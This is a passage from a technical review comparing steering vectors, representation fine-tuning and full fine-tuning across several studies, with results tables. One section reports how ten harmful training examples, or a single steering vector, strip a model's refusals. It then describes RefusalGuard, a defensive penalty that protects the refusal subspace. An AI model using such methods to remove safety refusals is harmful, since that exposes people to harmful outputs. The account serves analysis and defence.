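The vectors that Adila and colleagues trained by imitation trail full fine-tuning by 2.6 to 4.7 points in the three smaller models and by 1.7 in Llama 3.1 8B. The largest gap is on ListOps in Qwen3 4B, where they score 65.3%, against 77.1% for full fine-tuning and 74.0% for the rank-8 adapter. This fits the idea that tasks with varied intermediate steps need an edit that adapts to the state. But a rank-1 adapter, which does adapt to the state, scored only 63.6%, so adapting along a single direction was not enough.

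Vectors also compared well with LoFiT and JoLA, the two methods that edit attention heads. On Llama 3.1 8B, those methods averaged about 9 points below full fine-tuning. Most of that gap comes from Winogrande, where both scored around 50%, apparently because training failed. LoFiT also edited every head in this comparison, although it is meant to edit only a small selection.

A harder test starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. The LessWrong post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes training vectors to predict example conversations while keeping the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base frozen. The vectors, one at each of the 36 layers, had about 92,000 parameters in total, and training them took between 15 minutes and three hours on a consumer graphics card. The edited model answered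 questions, followed instructions and referred to itself as an AI assistant.

Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the model on 25 short tasks for helpfulness, coherence, following instructions and ending its turns properly. With the best vectors, the model scored close to Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The main weakness was that it often failed to stop and wrote the user's next message as well. With one set of vectors at 1.5 times its trained strength, conversations typically lasted six to eight exchanges before this happened. More training data did not help with stopping and may have made it worse, perhaps because the loss also covered the user's messages.

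The evaluation is small, and the author warns that the scores don't always match the experience of using the model. The highest scores came from a setup with three vectors per layer: one after attention, one after the feed-forward part and one at the end of the layer. The last two accidentally duplicate each other in a model that does not normalise the feed-forward output. The author noticed that they became nearly redundant and plans to drop one.

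The title overstates the result, since the vectors came from imitating a dataset made for post-training. Storing the vectors as biases would make this ordinary supervised fine-tuning of very few parameters. Still, the experiment suggests that the base model already contained most of what it needed to act as an assistant. The vectors had lengths of around 0.5 in the early layers and less in later ones, while the base model's hidden states had lengths in the hundreds.

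### Diverse preferences

A single task or role gives a constant vector a fairly uniform job. General preference data do not, because a better answer may be shorter for one prompt and longer for another. Ferrao and colleagues argue that a fixed vector has too little capacity for this. They trained an adapter at one layer of Gemma 2 2B on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of preferred and rejected answers. Their adapter reads the hidden state and decides which features of a sparse autoencoder to strengthen or weaken for each token. They compared it with fixed vectors by the preference loss on held-out pairs:

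| Edit to Gemma 2 2B | Preference loss |
|---|---|
| None | 6.99 |
| Difference of means | 5.64 |
| Difference of means, computed from autoencoder features | 5.39 |
| Adapter that depends on the state | 2.58 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.19 |

The gap is large, but the edit being constant may explain only part of it. Both fixed vectors were extracted at one layer, without training on the preference loss. The adapter was trained on that loss for ten epochs and has roughly 150 million parameters, compared with 2,304 for the vector. The loss for the plain difference of means was still falling slightly at the highest strength tested.

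Ferrao and colleagues extend their conclusion to trained vectors such as BiPO's, which they did not test. A vector trained on the same pairs would probably have done better than 5.39, and training one at every layer would probably have done better still. It is unclear whether either would have come close to 2.58, and the argument about conflicting prompts makes it doubtful, even though later layers can give a constant vector different effects on different inputs.

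### Does freezing the weights prevent side effects?

The same adapter did a lot of damage even though every model weight stayed frozen. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 53.5% to 7.1% with the adapter, and to 4.4% with full fine-tuning on the same data. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 75.7% to zero with the adapter, although a publicly available, fully fine-tuned version scored 77.8%. The models' writing also got much worse. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and one sample answer had no spaces between most of its words. The adapted models had a much lower preference loss than the originals, so the loss was a very poor guide to the quality of the text.

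Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, and representation fine-tuning seems to share this problem. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on just ten harmful examples, once with LoRA and once with ReFT. With both methods, compliance with harmful requests rose during training, and hidden states for harmful prompts moved away from the subspace associated with refusal in the original model. After LoRA training, Llama complied with 69 to 75% of the requests in three standard tests. The paper shows the comparison with ReFT only as curves over training and gives no matching final percentages, so the two methods can't be ranked precisely.

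A single BiPO vector made Llama 2 comply with most malicious questions. The model's behaviour depends on its hidden states, which an edit can change even when the weights are frozen.

RefusalGuard adds a penalty to LoReFT that discourages it from moving states within the refusal subspace:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde h - h)\rVert^2$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the edited state and $P_{\text{ref}}$ projects onto the refusal subspace, which the researchers extract from the original model before training. If the first coordinate is the refusal subspace and an edit adds $(0.5, 2)$, the penalty is $0.25\lambda$, because movement along the second coordinate is not penalized. After training on the same ten examples, compliance was 0.9% to 2% in Llama and 1.3% to 3% in Gemma 2 9B.

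An edit to the stream suits this kind of constraint because the training loss can directly measure how far the edit moves a state in a protected direction. But Llama was less accurate on word problems with RefusalGuard (67%) than after LoRA (76%). The main results also leave out plain ReFT, so they don't show how much the penalty itself affects safety or accuracy. In this test, all the training examples were harmful, so a method could score well simply by learning less from them.

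### Practical tests of the border

Neither the training signal nor the number of parameters separates steering from fine-tuning. It is more useful to ask what someone can do with the finished edit:

| Edit | Merge into the weights | Change its strength | Switch per request | Read as one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at one layer, all tokens | yes, as a bias | yes | yes | yes |
| Vectors at every layer, all tokens | yes, as biases | yes | yes | not generally |
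| Prompt-only vector | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Low-rank map of the stream | not exactly | yes, with less predictable effects | yes | only partly, at rank 1 |
| LoRA | yes | yes | yes, if not merged | no |
| Full fine-tuning | already there | by mixing old and new weights | needs a second copy | no |

Merging removes the extra computation but gives every user the same edit. Someone who serves many versions of a model will prefer to keep the edits separate, so that requests with different edits can share one set of weights. At two bytes per number, a vector for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 260 kilobytes, while a second copy of the model takes about 16 gigabytes. LoRA updates can also stay separate, but this requires extra matrix multiplications. Removing either kind of edit restores the original model exactly, including any refusals that training had weakened.

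Changing the strength of a trained edit is always possible in principle, but the results may not form a meaningful scale. The assistant vectors of *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* have the form of steering vectors, yet multiplying them does not make the model more or less of an assistant. At three times the trained strength, the model tended to answer in Spanish, and above about four times it stopped immediately. At a strength of −1, it still wrote conversations but rarely ended its turns. For BiPO's persona vectors and the relationship-seeking vector of Kirk and colleagues, strength controlled the degree of the target behavior much better, at least over a limited range. Training at several strengths, or with both signs, may matter more for getting a meaningful scale than whether the edit acts on weights or activations.

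The last test is the hardest to pass. A vector at one layer is a single direction by construction, though its name may still misdescribe what it does. Training a vector at every layer produces many directions, and those that Sinii and colleagues trained at different layers had little in common. A rank-1 map writes along a single direction, but the size and sign of the edit depend on the hidden state, so the direction alone does not determine the effect.

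A complex edit can also be readable. Ferrao and colleagues' adapter acts through autoencoder features that have descriptions, so they could switch off whole groups of them in Gemma 2 2B. Switching off the features related to formatting and style raised the preference loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off those related to honesty, safety and similar concepts raised it only to 2.63. So the adapter had met its preference objective mainly by changing formatting and style. A language model had sorted the features into these groups, and its labels for the honesty and safety group agreed only moderately with a human's, but the difference in loss is large enough that the conclusion would hold despite a fair number of labeling mistakes.
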